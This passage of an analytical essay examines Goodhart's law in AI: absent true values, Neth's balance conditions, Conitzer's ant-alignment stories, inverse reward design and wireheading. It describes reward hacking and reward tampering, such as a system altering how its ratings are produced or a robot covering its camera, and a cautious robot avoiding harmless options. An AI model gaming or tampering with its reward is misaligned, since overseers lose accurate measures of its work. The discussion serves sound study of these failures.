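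A concept from a mistaken theory sometimes still has a real counterpart. In the 1770s Joseph Priestley described a gas as "dephlogisticated air", meaning air without phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist. If he asked a modern chemist for more of it, the chemist would give him oxygen, and he would be satisfied, because his term still referred to a real gas. Wentworth likewise thinks that many concepts, such as "tree", correspond to patterns that even an alien would recognise. But we have no general method for finding the right counterpart, or for telling when there isn't one.

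### No single set of true values

The usual statement of Goodhart's law compares a proxy U with a person's true values V. In "Reducing Goodhart", a series of posts on AI systems that learn human values, Charlie Steiner argues that people have no such V. To extract values from a person, one has to decide which physical system counts as the person, what to do when they say different things at different times, and how to extend their preferences to new situations. Reasonable people could make these decisions differently and get different values.

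In the concluding post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner says that several accounts of what a person wants can fit the same brain and all be acceptable, and that we need not treat them as rival guesses about a hidden truth. He therefore wants to replace "absolute" Goodhart, in which an AI departs from fixed human values, with a "relative" version that compares different ways of modelling people.

This threatens premise 5, since a result can't depart from what somebody wanted if they didn't want any single thing. It doesn't make proxies any safer, though, because they can fail even when the goal is definite, which is the easiest case for a designer and the one that the theorems about Goodhart's law assume.

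Despite this objection, we can use a weaker standard and call a result a failure if it is worse than the alternative on every acceptable account of what a person wants. Suppose a client says she wants short reports, reads the long ones to the end, and gives her highest praise to those that agree with her. We could infer three different sets of preferences from what she says, reads and praises, and they would conflict over length and flattery. But none of them favours a report whose invented sources lose her a lawsuit, so we can call that report a failure without deciding between them. Someone still has to decide which accounts are acceptable, and that requires a judgement about people rather than a measurement.

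### How much has to be settled?

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) provides the mathematics for a standard of this kind, though not as an answer to Steiner. Neth, a philosopher, starts from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem that a robot with an incomplete proxy drives every omitted attribute to its lowest value, and asks what else has to be true for this to be bad.

He thinks their own condition, compactness, is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the disaster follows only if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. It is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a worst possible value, and proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

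His example has two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Neither can be negative, limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ at or below 20, and true value is x + y. The best attainable state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Maximising a proxy that counts only happiness gives 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. This total of 4.25 is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, but a slight gain if it started with 2 of each.

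Neth proposes two replacements for compactness. *Minimal Balance* requires that every best attainable state has more than the minimum of at least one omitted attribute. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted attribute is now above its minimum, and that every attainable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. In the example, Actual Balance holds when the world starts with 3 of each but not when it starts with 2 of each.

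| Condition | What it implies about maximising the proxy | What there must be a fact about |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | The loss can be as large as you like, if some omitted attribute can fall far enough | How large the differences in value between states are, relative to one another |
| Actual Balance | The world ends up worse than it started | Which states are better than which (some pairs may have no answer) |
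| Minimal Balance | The world ends up short of the best attainable state | Only which attainable states are best |

Premise 5 therefore needs much less than a complete set of true values. For the report-writer, Actual Balance requires only that the company prefers its present reports to any the system could write with no fact-checking. Most companies could confidently state that preference, whatever else they were unsure about. But the world with 2 of each shows that the condition is an assumption about each case. It is hard to verify when the proxy omits an attribute because nobody can measure it.

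Even so modest a standard depends on somebody being able to compare the outcomes.

### Options that the overseer can't conceive of

A company may never have considered a report in which every sentence is true but the crucial fact is missing. It can still judge one when it sees it, and it is natural to say that the company intended to exclude such reports all along. A harder case in *Magical Categories* is whether it is murder to switch off the life support of a patient with severe brain damage. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece can't teach anyone the answer, because nobody there was on life support. People who face that decision bring in moral considerations they never needed before. They are forming a view, and it would be odd to say that their earlier use of the word "dead" already contained it.

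In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer looks at options that the overseer couldn't understand even when shown them. No human can give an example of an option beyond human understanding, so he writes short memoirs by imagined people whom ants have somehow aligned with ant interests.

- In one, the people get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies. The ants have no concept of a farm and could never learn what was happening to them.
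- In another, the people may take only actions that ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the nest, but an antifungal treatment is off-limits, and many colonies die.
- In the last, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what ants would want if they understood what people understand. It decides, after some controversy, that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop faster.

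Conitzer doubts that the Council's question is meaningful, because ants that understood physics would be very different creatures. If the Council dropped the question and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own opinion of what is good for ants. He adds that if there are moral facts independent of what anyone wants, a superintelligent AI might discover them, and people could then worry less about the gaps in their instructions. But following those facts would replace the intended objective with a different standard, and people might not like what it required.

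For options like these, premise 5 looks false as stated, because the ants have no intention about relativistic travel for the result to match or violate. But the argument doesn't cover everything a superintelligent system might do. Ants respond clearly enough to anteaters that the farms violate a standard they already have, even if they will never know the farms exist. Conitzer also restricts his conclusion to AI as far above people as people are above ants. He acknowledges that many researchers have a more modest system in mind, whose plans people could understand with effort and help.

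### Treating the stated reward as evidence

If designers can't write down everything they want, a system might do better not to take what they wrote literally. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design*, in which the system treats its stated reward function as evidence about the intended one. It assumes that the designers chose a reward that would lead to good behaviour in the situations they had in mind:

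probability of the stated reward, given a true reward ∝ e^(β × true reward earned by following the stated one in training)

Here β measures how good the designers are at choosing. The system uses Bayes' theorem to work out which true rewards are likely, then plans cautiously across all of them.

In their example, designers write a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt to reach a target, and they don't think to mention lava. Suppose the robot then meets lava, and a short cut across it would save effort worth 2 points. Because there was no lava in training, the designers would have written the same reward whether they considered lava terrible (−10), neutral (0) or wonderful (+10). If the robot treats these as equally likely, lava is worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximises average reward would take the short cut to save the 2 points. A robot that plans for the worst case would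 value the short cut at −8 (−10 + 2) and go round.

So uncertainty about the goal isn't enough to keep the robot safe, and a cautious robot would also avoid harmless things. If the unfamiliar ground were a paved road instead of lava, the robot would avoid that too. The same caution would help the report-writer. If every source in its training examples was real, it can't tell from a reward for citing sources whether the company also wants invented ones. A cautious system would leave out invented sources, but it would also leave out a brilliant new kind of analysis that nobody had thought to ask for.

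A more basic limit is that the method can consider only goals that its designers have given it the means to represent. It also relies on a model of how people choose rewards, and if that model is wrong, the system will confidently infer goals that nobody has. Neth argues that learning somebody's preferences is no easier than constructing their utility function, because under standard assumptions knowing one is equivalent to knowing the other. And if the designers had no view about lava, even implicitly, the robot has nothing to infer.

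### Which failures can be defined without an intention?

| Failure | What an observer can identify without knowing what anyone intended | What is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Goodhart's law | Two measured quantities were correlated, and the correlation broke down when somebody pushed one of them up | Which of the two was the goal |
| Super-stimulus | An input excites a detector more than any natural example does | What the detector is for |
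| Wireheading | The reward rose because the system changed the process that measures or delivers it | In unclear cases, which changes are part of normal operation |

Goodhart's original remark about statistical regularities doesn't assume that anyone has a goal, and neither do Gao and colleagues' curves, which compare one reward model with another. But calling one quantity a proxy for a second assumes that somebody cares about the second. If people wanted balance sheets that show 3 per cent in reserve, and didn't care whether banks were stable, accountants who produced those balance sheets would be giving people what they wanted.

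For super-stimuli in animals, the history of selection can take the place of an intended objective, though the frog example showed that this has limits. Artificial detectors have a purpose only because their designers or users gave them one. Nobody has decided what a language model's preferences are for, so the "euphoric" images were hard to classify.

Of the three concepts, wireheading comes closest to having a definition that doesn't mention anyone's intentions. An observer who knew how a ratings file worked, but not what the company wanted, could still see that the ratings no longer depended on the reviewer. In less clear cases, such as the robot that covers its camera, whether the behaviour counts as wireheading depends on what the designers expected. Some clear cases, such as a patient taking morphine after an operation, aren't failures.
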